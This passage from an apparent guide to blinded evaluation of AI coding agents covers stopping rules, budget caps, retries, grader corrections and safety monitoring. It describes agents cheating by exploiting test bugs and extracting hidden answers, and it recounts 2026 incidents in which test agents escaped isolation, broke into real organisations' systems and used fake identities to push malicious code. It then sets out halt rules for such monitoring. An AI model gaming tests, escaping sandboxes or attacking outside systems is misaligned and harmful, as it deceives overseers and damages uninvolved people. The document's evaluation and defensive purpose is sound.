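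An unreliable signal still causes bias. In the earlier example with two halves and a true lead of five points, an evaluator who stopped after every lucky first half reported six points on average. Suppose she sees only a token display, which correctly indicates three times out of four whether the first half was lucky. She stops when the display looks good, and in these campaigns she reports seven points on average. In the others she continues and reports four on average. The overall average is 5.5 points, so seeing the display causes half as much bias as seeing the scores.

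Coding agents tend to spend longer on runs that fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that, on SWE-bench Verified, failed runs had 18.5% more steps than successful ones for SWE-agent and 82.5% more for OpenHands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a series of changes to make to the same program, found that failing attempts produced more output than successful ones even within the same round. It cautions that a difficult starting point may cause both the failure and the extra effort.

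Task difficulty affects the relationship between run length and failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. An agent's failed runs were longer than its successful runs on other tasks, because agents fail more often on hard tasks and hard tasks take longer. Among different agents on the same task, failed runs were shorter than successful ones.

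An operator who compares A's tokens with B's on identical tasks could therefore easily misjudge which is ahead. The display can still bias the result against A if she stops whenever A appears to be ahead and A is usually behind at those moments.

### Caps on dollars and caps on runs

At one dollar per 100,000 tokens, an average success in the token example costs $1 and an average failure $2. A budget of $300 pays for about 230 runs by an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but only about 176 by one that succeeds 30% of the time. The budget therefore acts as a hidden stopping rule, because the scores influence when the campaign ends even if nobody has looked at them. Anyone who knows that the money ran out after 230 runs can also work out that the average run cost about $1.30, which implies a success rate of about 70%.

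A tiny budget shows how this can bias the average. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 50%, each success costs $1, each failure costs $2, and the team has $2. The harness starts a new run whenever money is left and counts the last run even if it overspends. Half the time the first run fails and uses up the budget, so the team reports 0%. Otherwise the first run succeeds and leaves money for a second, so the team reports 100% or 50% with equal probability. The reported rate averages 37.5% because a failure on the first run ends the campaign, while a success allows another run that may fail.

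If the harness instead discards a run that overspends, a success followed by a failure counts as 100%, and the average report is exactly 50%. The bias also shrinks as the budget grows. With a $300 budget, the rule that counts the last run understates the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990), in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations*, found that the bias of the average over all runs completed within a time budget shrinks faster than in inverse proportion to the budget.

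A strict cap therefore does little harm to the average in a long campaign that executes one run at a time. The danger is greater in large campaigns, which execute many runs at once. Suppose 500 runs start together, successes take one hour, and failures take two. If the team discards whatever is unfinished after 90 minutes, only successes remain. Adding machines does not help, because each one loses its failures in the same way. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991), in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint*, showed that unless run lengths have an upper limit, the estimate is guaranteed to converge on the true value only if at least some machines are allowed to continue past any fixed deadline.

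Dollar caps also weaken tests for dangerous capabilities, because they provide the least evidence when the team most wants to report that the model cannot do the task. If every run fails, $300 pays for 150 runs, and the upper 95% bound on the success rate is 2.0%. A cap of 300 runs would lower the bound to 1.0%.

If the plan fixes the number of runs, only the cost varies. The team can limit the cost by setting the same token limit for every run of both agents. At 400,000 tokens per run, 2,000 runs cannot cost more than $8,000, and would probably cost about $3,000. A team that cannot set aside $8,000 can keep a dollar ceiling as an emergency stop. If spending reaches the ceiling, the team can take the tasks in their shuffled order and analyse only those before the first task with a missing run from either agent. It should also hide the running total from anyone who can raise the ceiling, since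 spending reveals how the agents are doing.

### Predicting failure from the first steps

Operators often like to watch what an agent is doing, if only to check that it has not frozen. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well a few steps of a coding agent's work predict whether it will succeed. They trained small language models on 61,315 excerpts from finished runs on 4,867 tasks. Each excerpt contained the step number and the last three actions with their results. The label depended on the outcome of the whole run, so the models learned which early behaviour tends to precede failure.

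Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 1,523 runs by agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. At the fifth step, the AUC for GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.642 on Verified and 0.645 on Pro, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.604 and 0.645. Successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna had a median length of 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so the scores predict failure better than guessing well before a typical run ends.

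The step number alone was almost useless for predicting failure among runs that had already cost about the same (AUCs between 0.471 and 0.528), so the signal came from the text. The final length of a run was still informative, since failed runs were longer than successful ones for both agents on both benchmarks.

Failure scores with an AUC of 0.64 are weak evidence about one run, but a campaign has thousands of runs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, averaging them over 1,000 independent runs gives the success rate to within about 12 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to identify the winner of a close comparison, but it would distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 50%. Claude Opus 5, given the same kind of excerpts from throughout the Sonnet runs on Verified, reached an AUC of 0.747, which would narrow the range to about seven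 points either way. (That AUC deserves some extra caution because Liang and colleagues disclose that they collected most of the large models' predictions after seeing the first results.) A progress display should therefore show no text from the runs, not even the latest command. To show that an agent is still running, it can display a light that stays green as long as the harness has received any reply in the past ten minutes.

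Liang and colleagues built their monitor to save money by stopping runs that will probably fail. An evaluator who used one for the same purpose would change the scores. In their replay of 213 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna had solved 144 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved 107, a gap of 17 percentage points. The monitor would have stopped 40 of Luna's successful runs and nine of Sonnet's, leaving 104 and 98, a gap of three percentage points. Liang and colleagues had set the thresholds for both agents to lose at most 5% of successes in the calibration runs. Such a monitor belongs in a campaign only if it is part of the system under test.

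### Figures for both agents together

Pooling means combining the figures for A and B before anyone sees them. In the example campaign, the pooled success rate is 49.5%, which is consistent with 52% for A and 47% for B, or the reverse. Pooling doesn't work if the evaluator is testing only one agent, because the success rate over all runs is then the same result she was trying to hide.

Pooled rates can still reveal how two agents compare. If the pooled rate is 49.5% and a public leaderboard shows that agent B usually scores 47%, anyone can double the pooled rate, subtract 47 and estimate agent A's score at 52%. A pooled rate of 98% means that the agents' scores differ by at most four points. If A's runs finish sooner, the early pooled rate mostly reflects A's results. A program should therefore calculate pooled rates only over tasks that both agents have completed, and display them only at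 a few planned times.

Medical researchers use pooled data to adjust the size of a trial. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how much outcomes vary between patients, which planners can only guess in advance. In blinded sample-size re-estimation, a statistician measures this variation partway through the trial without knowing who received which treatment. A formula in the plan then gives the new number of patients.

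The evaluator can do the same for A and B. Her plan assumed a standard deviation of 40 points in the difference per task. To detect a true lead of eight points about four times out of five, she needs

*n* = (2.8 × 40 / 8)² = 196 tasks,

which she rounded up to 200. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. After 80 tasks, a program swaps the labels A and B at random within each task and reports only the standard deviation of the differences. If it is 50 points, the formula gives 306 tasks, and she extends the campaign without knowing who is ahead. As in the earlier test on scrambled data, the lead has almost no effect on this figure.

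This extension differs from adding tasks after a disappointing p-value because the scrambled data do not reveal the direction of the result. The plan must still specify the formula, when to apply it and the maximum number of tasks. The method fails for a single agent's success rate, *p*, because the standard deviation of pass/fail scores is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). A standard deviation of 0.46 means the agent succeeds about 30% or 70% of the time, and most evaluators would know which was more likely.

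### Broken runs that look complete

Finished runs and server errors are the safest figures to display, but they can look perfect while the campaign isn't measuring what it should. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026), a company's report on its own memory engine, gives an example. The engine finds stored conversations for a language model to use when it answers questions. In one run of a 500-question benchmark, a mismatched access key kept the language model from receiving any memories. It still answered every question and the logs showed no errors, so a display would have shown 500 finished questions and no failures.

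Two other runs in the same report hit a usage limit, and the provider returned its limit message in place of all 500 answers. Kim's validity check counted blank answers, and the message was not blank, so these runs passed. Kim discarded them and measured again.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether language models find more planted defects when they review code a second time. For one experiment, Kwon planned 24 pairs of runs, with reviewers from two model families. The harness counted directories and recorded all 24 pairs as complete and ready to score, but the file needed for the main measure existed for only 16 of the 24 runs in each arm, and only two pairs had the planned set of reviewers. The harness had also looked for second-round failures under first-round file names, so 16 runs that had failed when a quota ran out were treated as clean.

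Kwon also tried to recognise failures by searching for a list of typical error messages. The search for 429, the standard code for too many requests, matched part of the number 4294967295 in a reviewer's comment. The search also missed real quota failures whose wording was not on the list. In another part of the study, a grading model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning for two of 17 units and returned empty answers with an exit code that indicated success. With those answers missing, the share under study was 100%, compared with 85.4% in the full sample.

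All these displays showed a run as successful if no known error appeared. Kwon recommends checking instead for direct evidence of success, such as an output from every planned reviewer.

### Checks that do not read the scores

An evaluator can derive positive checks by following a run from start to finish and asking what each stage must produce if it works.

| Stage | What a working run must show | A fault it would catch |
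|---|---|---|
| Input | The first request has the planned hash, and the number of files, tools or memories supplied is as expected | Kim's run without memories |
| Participants | Every planned model has replied, under the expected version name | Kwon's missing reviewers |
| Ending | The model stopped because it had finished, or at a limit named in the plan | The grading model that ran out of output |
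| Output | The output has the required format, and few outputs are identical | The limit message returned 500 times |
| Grading | The grader has returned a valid verdict for every run | The airline benchmark whose grader skipped half of one agent's runs |
| Analysis | The analysis program can load a record for all 2,000 runs | Kwon's count of directories |

The last check works only if it uses the same loading code and files as the final analysis. Kwon's harness failed because it counted something other than what the main measure required.

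A program can perform the output check by comparing hashes, so nobody has to read an answer. It can also check the recording. Yang and colleagues replayed the commands in recorded runs, or used snapshots taken during them, and compared the final patch with the one on record. The patches matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and the researchers excluded the other three. They note that a matching final patch does not prove that every intermediate step was correct.

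Graders need to be tested on solutions already known to be right or wrong. Before their experiments, Yang and colleagues ran the hidden tests on the reference solution to each of 304 tasks from two software projects. Only 293 of the solutions passed, so they dropped the other 11 tasks, where even a correct repair might have failed. An evaluator can repeat this check during a campaign by submitting one reference solution, which should pass, and one empty patch, which should fail, after every 100 runs. Operators may see these two scores because they show whether the grader is working and contain no information about A or B.

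Some positive checks leak information about scores. Runs that end at the length limit have usually failed, so operators who saw a count of them for each agent could roughly estimate the scores. A program can instead watch the count and display only an alarm. If 2% of runs reached the limit in the pilot, the evaluator might set the alarm at 20%. While the alarm stays silent, operators learn only that the share is below 20%, which they already expected, so the alarm comes close to meeting the criterion. An alarm set at 3% would leak more, because operators could infer from its silence that an agent was doing about as well as in the pilot.

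If the alarm goes off, operators learn that something is wrong with one agent's runs, or that the agent is doing very badly. Someone with no say over the campaign should look at the hidden data first and report only whether the fault meets the plan's definition of an invalid run.

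## Retries, invalid runs and corrections

The plan for comparing agents A and B has to define an invalid run before anyone sees a score. An invalid run is one that did not carry out the planned test, for example because the machine crashed or the agent never received its files. The definition should depend on the cause of the fault, because evaluators who judge validity by the score will find faults mostly in the runs they want to repeat.

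### What rerunning failures does to a score

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every run, and the evaluator reruns each failure once. Of 1,000 runs, 500 succeed at first and the reruns add 250 successes, so the score is 75%. Few evaluators would rerun every failure, but many would rerun a tenth of them because they looked suspicious. If those 50 runs were ordinary failures, the reruns add 25 successes and raise the score from 50% to 52.5%. That 2.5-point gain is half of A's lead over B.

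If *p* is the success rate and *r* is the share of failures that the evaluator reruns, the new score is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)*p*.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, failures cluster on hard tasks, where a second attempt will probably fail too. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest, rerunning every failure raises the score from 50% to 66%.

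Rerunning a random tenth of each agent's failures would raise A's score from 52% to about 54.5% and B's from 47% to about 49.5%. A would keep its five-point lead, although both scores would be too high. But an evaluator who expects A to win will probably find more of A's failures suspicious than B's.

The 75% figure correctly measures how often the agent succeeds within two attempts, rather than one. An evaluator can publish it as a two-attempt success rate if the plan gave both agents a second attempt. Reruns are also harmless when their cause is unrelated to the outcome. If a power cut destroys 100 runs at random and the harness repeats them all, the expected score is still 50%.

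### Which errors permit a retry

A fault should permit a retry if its cause was outside the agent and a program can recognise it without reading the answer. A server error that arrives before the model has produced any output meets both conditions, so the harness can send the request again. Timeouts and exhausted token limits usually result from the agent's conduct, so they count as failures. A run also counts as a failure if the agent deletes a file that the harness needs, even though the log will show a harness error. Some broken runs look complete, so the definition of a retryable fault should also cover runs that fail the positive checks described earlier, for example because an input was missing.

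Even a neutral retry rule can inflate the measured success rate when runs are long. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, successful runs take one hour, failed runs take two, and a server fault interrupts 10% of active runs each hour. Then 90% of would-be successes finish without interruption, but only 81% of would-be failures do. If the harness restarts every interrupted run until it finishes, 52.6% of the finished runs will be successes. Dropping the interrupted runs gives the same 52.6%, and counting them as failures gives 45%. With a fault rate of 1% per hour, restarting gives 50.3%, so the problem matters only when faults are common. When they are, the harness should save each run's state regularly and resume from the last saved point.

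Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out incomplete runs before their analysis in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a transcript-reading guide from UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several other organisations. They add that the right treatment of incomplete data depends on the purpose of the analysis. For long agent runs, this filter can cause the bias just described.

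A similar question arises about failed human attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length as the average time of successful human attempts. In a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that also considering failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

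The plan should also limit the number of retries, because a task that crashes three times in a row probably has a broken environment. The first valid attempt should count, whatever its score. If the harness retries a run that seems lost and the original later turns up complete, the evaluator must not choose between the two.

### Resuming after an interruption

When a campaign resumes after stopping entirely, the harness should continue down the original shuffled list without repeating or changing any finished run. If an agent had submitted its work but the grader had not scored it, the harness should grade the stored output.

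Runs in progress need more care, because long runs are more likely than short ones to be under way at any given moment. If successful runs take one hour and failed runs take two, about two thirds of the runs in progress would have failed. If 50 of A's runs are under way when the harness stops, about 17 would have succeeded. Restarting all 50 gives each a new 50% chance of success, so the expected number of successes rises to 25. The extra eight successes raise A's score over 1,000 runs by 0.8 points. One interruption has little effect, but an operator who can pause and restart the campaign at will could add several points this way. Continuing the runs from saved states avoids the bias.

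### When the model changes

A developer can replace the model behind an API while an evaluation campaign is running. According to *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR learned on 11 November 2025 that the version it had was final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR obtained the report's results after this notice, except for some labelled as coming from an earlier version.

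Repeating a test because of a bug is legitimate, but a developer has more motive to look for bugs when a model scores badly than when it scores well. The evaluator should therefore ask what the bug was, repeat all the runs it could have affected, and keep the first results on record.

A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing the version name, for instance by storing the model's numbers at lower precision. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare results on a few exploratory items with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. That check belongs in the pilot. During the campaign, the harness can run the same 20 pilot tasks five times a day on each model and compare each day's success rate with the first day's. Evaluators may look at these scores because they are not part of the result. With 100 runs a day, however, each daily rate has a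 standard error of up to five points, so this comparison would clearly reveal only changes of about 14 points or more.

### A rule for agents A and B

The continuation rule for single runs could read as follows.

1. Each of the 2,000 planned runs gets one score, from its first valid attempt.
2. If the provider returns a server error or a rate limit before any output arrives, the harness sends the same request again, up to ten times within an hour. The waiting time does not count towards the agent's time limit.
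3. An attempt is invalid if the machine or network fails before the agent submits its work, if the first request does not match its planned hash, or if the provider returns an error message or the wrong model version in place of a reply. A program decides this from error codes, hashes and version names.
4. Wrong answers, refusals, malformed output, timeouts and exhausted token limits count as failures. So does a pass that the agent obtained by exploiting a fault in the test.
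5. After an invalid attempt, the harness continues from the last sound saved state, or starts again on a clean machine if there is none. It makes at most three attempts. If all three are invalid, the run is missing.
6. The main analysis averages the remaining runs on the task, and drops the task for both agents if either has none left. A second analysis counts missing runs as failures. If more than 2% of either agent's runs are missing, the campaign is inconclusive.
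7. After an interruption, the harness resumes the shuffled list and repeats no finished run.
8. If either model changes before both agents have completed the first 160 tasks on the list, the campaign starts again for both. If the change comes later, the campaign ends, and the analysis uses the tasks before the first incomplete one.
9. If a fault is not covered by this rule, a colleague who has seen no scores and does not know which agent is which decides what to do. The decision applies to every run with that fault.

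The numbers are a matter of judgement, but each has a reason. If 2% of A's runs are missing, its score can change by at most two points, less than half the lead. Ending at 160 tasks increases the standard error from 2.8 points to 3.2, which is better than paying for the whole campaign twice. Because the rule depends only on counts, hashes and error codes, the evaluator can apply it without learning which model is ahead.

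Counting refusals as failures suits a comparison of how well the agents do the job. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards would need a different rule.

### Correcting only the failures

Retry rules cover runs that broke down, but a grader can also give a wrong score to a run that worked. Reviewing only the runs graded as failures raises the score, even if the grader's errors cancel out. If an agent's true score is 50% and the grader wrongly failed 40 of its 1,000 runs and wrongly passed 40 others, correcting only the wrong failures raises the reported score to 54%.

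Reading all 1,000 transcripts would solve the problem but take a long time. The reviewer can instead draw 100 of the 500 passes and 100 of the 500 failures at random. She should find about eight errors in each group. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40 wrong passes and 40 wrong failures, so the estimated correction is zero, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Reviewing these 200 transcripts therefore gives a better estimate than reviewing all 500 failures.

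*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented errors that made agents' scores too high or too low. Some agents inflated their scores by finding the answers online or copying a fix from the code's later history. On one benchmark, overly strict grading underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that most errors lower an agent's score.

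In their own case study, however, they looked only for errors that could lower scores. They examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks, and measured how often an agent would solve a task five times out of five. They started with tasks that almost no agent had solved, then used language models to flag faulty tasks, with a rubric that skipped any run the benchmark had marked as a success. They also checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's written policy, eight were ambiguous, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

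By these figures, the agents averaged only 1.6% on the excluded tasks. The evidence that those tasks were faulty comes from the manual checks, which identified a specific defect in each one. The higher average is not evidence in itself, because dropping the 25 hardest tasks from a faultless benchmark would also raise it steeply. The search could not have found tasks whose graders accepted wrong solutions, so 40.0% may be too high even for the remaining tasks.

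Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues excluded. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. A reviewer who knows the scores could defend several lists of faulty tasks, and each would give a different average score.

### The conflict in current guidance

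The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice in AI evaluation. It describes a demanding form, in which the team approves the experiments, and even draft reports of results, before it starts setting up the model for testing. But the guide also advises teams to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs, as part of debugging during the evaluation, which may lead them to rerun the affected part.

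An evaluator can get around her preregistered plan if, while the campaign is running, she learns which runs failed, looks for reasons, and decides which of them to repeat. The guide tells her to document the issues she finds and any remedies. This is useful, but readers still can't tell how many faults in successful runs she missed because she never looked for them.

The grading fault that Liu found shows that there are good reasons for the advice on debugging. The guide is written mainly for automated tests of models and formally excludes evaluations of agents, though it describes many of its practices as applicable to them.

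The blinded procedure removes most of the conflict. The evaluator reads transcripts freely during the pilot, then reads none until unblinding. The guide makes this separation easier by recommending small debugging runs before the full run and log labels that distinguish the two. After unblinding, she can read the full run's transcripts under a rule that treats passes and failures alike.

Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts from both passes and failures, and looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. If a program searches the transcripts for some behaviour, they recommend also checking a sample of those it did not flag. The people who check the program's labels should ideally not know those labels or what result the researcher expects.

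Their worked example is less balanced. They gave a model ten attempts at each of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and began reading the runs because the scores were unexpectedly low. They found that the model had sometimes refused to continue in the low-scoring runs, and they suggest that one could rerun the tasks it refused. A refused run has almost always failed, so rerunning it can hardly lower the score. The refusals were real, and anyone who wants to know the model's full ability should deal with them. But if the scores had been unexpectedly high for some other reason, the same team might have started by reading the successful runs.

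### When a one-sided rule is defensible

METR's 2024 advice to evaluators openly favored corrections that raise scores. METR distinguished real limits of ability from spurious failures, such as refusals, software bugs and badly formatted answers. It told evaluators to correct every spurious failure in the final test by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the fault and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. Evaluators were not to use their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and METR regarded a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

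The aim was to estimate the most a model could do. Someone who steals a model may be able to remove its refusals with a small amount of further training. A developer may also prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one could delay the release. A rule that allows only upward corrections removes the developer's easiest way to lower the score.

Correcting only wrong failures or only wrong passes is defensible if the report claims only the corresponding bound. An agent that scores 54% after a reviewer has corrected only the wrong failures can solve at most about 54% of the tasks, apart from sampling error. If the reviewer corrects only the wrong passes, the score is a lower bound instead. Neither bound is a fair estimate of the agent's performance or should be compared with a competitor's uncorrected score. A company that used METR's old rule to advertise agent A would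 be presenting an upper bound as a typical result.

METR used a program to search 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for cheating. The program flagged 27 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 and rescored those as failures. This reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR also read many failed runs and identified seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR reported this only as a side estimate and called the method "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. Excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. When METR decided both questions in the model's favour, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which it still considered far from concerning, so the choice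 of rule does not affect the conclusion.

### Three time horizons for one model

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and published three estimates from the same data.

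| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 20 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is longer than these tasks under the third rule and shorter under the first two.

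No rule can establish what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, counting them as successes assumes that it could have, and discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

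A rule for scoring cheating can favor some models even when it is applied to all of them, because models cheat at different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a 2026 benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Suppose two models would each solve half the tasks honestly, but one cheats successfully on 11% of its runs and the other on 78%, regardless of task difficulty. If cheating counts as failure, they score 44.5% and 11%. If it counts as success, they score 55.5% and 89%, which reverses the ranking. Rates in an ordinary campaign may be much lower, as METR's 14 cases in 385 runs suggest.

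The evaluator of A and B should therefore choose her rule for handling runs with cheating in advance, and also publish the results under the other two rules. Better still, she could close the loophole and repeat all runs on the affected tasks, including the honest ones. Repeating only the runs with cheating would give a second attempt only to the agent that cheated.

### Corrections after unblinding

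The evaluator will discover some faults only when she opens the results. She should then publish the planned results, the corrected results, a description of the fault and a list of the runs it affected.

Before opening any transcripts, she should also decide how many to read. She should draw them at random, in equal numbers from A's passes, A's failures, B's passes and B's failures. With the number fixed, she can't keep reading until she finds an error whose correction improves the result. A colleague can remove the agents' names and the scores, so that whoever judges whether a repair works doesn't know the grader's decision.

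When she finds a fault in one run, she should describe it by its cause and search all 2,000 runs for it before changing any score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a problem occurs among passes and among failures. For instance, if agents exploited a loophole only in runs that failed, it did not inflate their scores. If the fault was in the grader, she should regrade every stored output with the repaired grader. If it was in the environment, she has to repeat the affected runs, whether they passed or failed. If a task is faulty, she should drop it for both agents, preferably after two people have independently judged it faulty.

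The same approach applies to errors in the analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model behind METR's time horizons. Fixing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less. METR adds that its results depend more on modelling assumptions as models come close to solving the whole task set. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

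Suppose the planned analysis gives A a lead of 5.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 10.5. The evaluator then discovers that the grader rejected correct repairs that renamed a file. Regrading all 2,000 outputs turns 14 of A's failures and four of B's into passes. The lead grows to 6.0 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 11.5 and a p-value of 0.03. The corrected lead is the better estimate, because the fault was real and she applied the fix to every run. But the p-value is valid only if she would have searched just as hard for grader faults after a different result, which no reader can verify. She should report that the difference was not significant in the planned analysis but was significant in the corrected one. If she needs to name a winner, she can test both agents on new tasks with the corrected grader.

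## Watching agents for harm while results stay hidden

Blinded execution keeps transcripts closed until the campaign is over, because they usually show whether a run succeeded. This is harmless if the agents can damage only a disposable test machine. But agents under test have reached real systems, and a team that has agreed not to read transcripts could let an attack on a stranger's computers continue undetected until unblinding, which may be days later. After one case of agents reaching real systems, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

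### Three incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put the agents in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations and relied instead on general security monitoring of its networks and accounts.

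That monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI says that responders traced an alert on 27 June to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, then resumed the evaluations two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI first contacted the company as a customer whose data might be affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to start halting the runs. The next day it found evidence that its own agents were involved.

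OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had given them access. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic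 found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

UK AISI noticed its incident sooner. It was comparing two simulated networks for cyber tests, using seven models and 122 runs, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no monitor built for the evaluation. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

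None of the three organisations describes hiding transcripts from its staff. The transcripts were available, but nobody read them in time, and nobody could have read them all, since each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The evaluations had no live monitor with the power to halt them, and in June OpenAI also had no rule requiring a halt after an alert. A blinded campaign can have both a live monitor and a rule of this kind.

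### Dividing the roles

A safety monitor watches what the agents do and can halt them, but makes no decisions about the results. The people who decide whether to continue, rerun or repair see neither the transcripts nor the scores. In the campaign comparing agents A and B, the monitor would be a program that checks every action and a person on call who opens a transcript when the program raises an alarm. That person may well learn that A is winning, but she can't extend the campaign, change the grader or choose what to publish.

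Clinical trials have long divided the work in a similar way. A data monitoring committee, a small group of physicians and statisticians, reviews the accumulating results while the trial team stays blind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described how these committees work in its 2006 guidance for sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials. A written charter covers the committee's meetings, its members' conflicts of interest and who may see interim data. The FDA advises sponsors to have a statistician who isn't involved in managing the trial prepare the committee's reports. Sponsor staff may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and data quality, but not the closed session, where members compare the treatment groups. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides.

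Under the 1998 international guideline ICH E9, investigators should hear only whether the trial will continue, stop or change its procedures. The committee keeps records of its meetings, including the interim results it saw, and reviewers can inspect them after the trial ends.

A safety monitor for AI agents needs more power than such a committee but less information. The committee meets every few months and gives advice, but an agent can attack someone's server within minutes, so the monitor must be able to halt runs itself. The committee has to know how well a drug works because patients may reasonably accept some risk in return for a benefit. The owner of an attacked server never agreed to take part and gains nothing from A's success rate. The monitor therefore has no reason to weigh harm against scores, and its charter can forbid it to look at the scores.

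### Halt criteria and alarms

The charter should state which actions lead to which response. For agents that repair software on isolated machines, it could contain these rules.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent tries to reach an address that is not on the permitted list | Block the action, end the run and alert the person on call |
| An agent reaches an outside system, contacts a real person or uses a password that the task did not supply | Pause every run of both agents |
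| Agents in separate runs exchange messages, or an agent alters the harness or its logs | Pause every run of both agents |
| The monitoring program stops receiving data | Pause every run of both agents |

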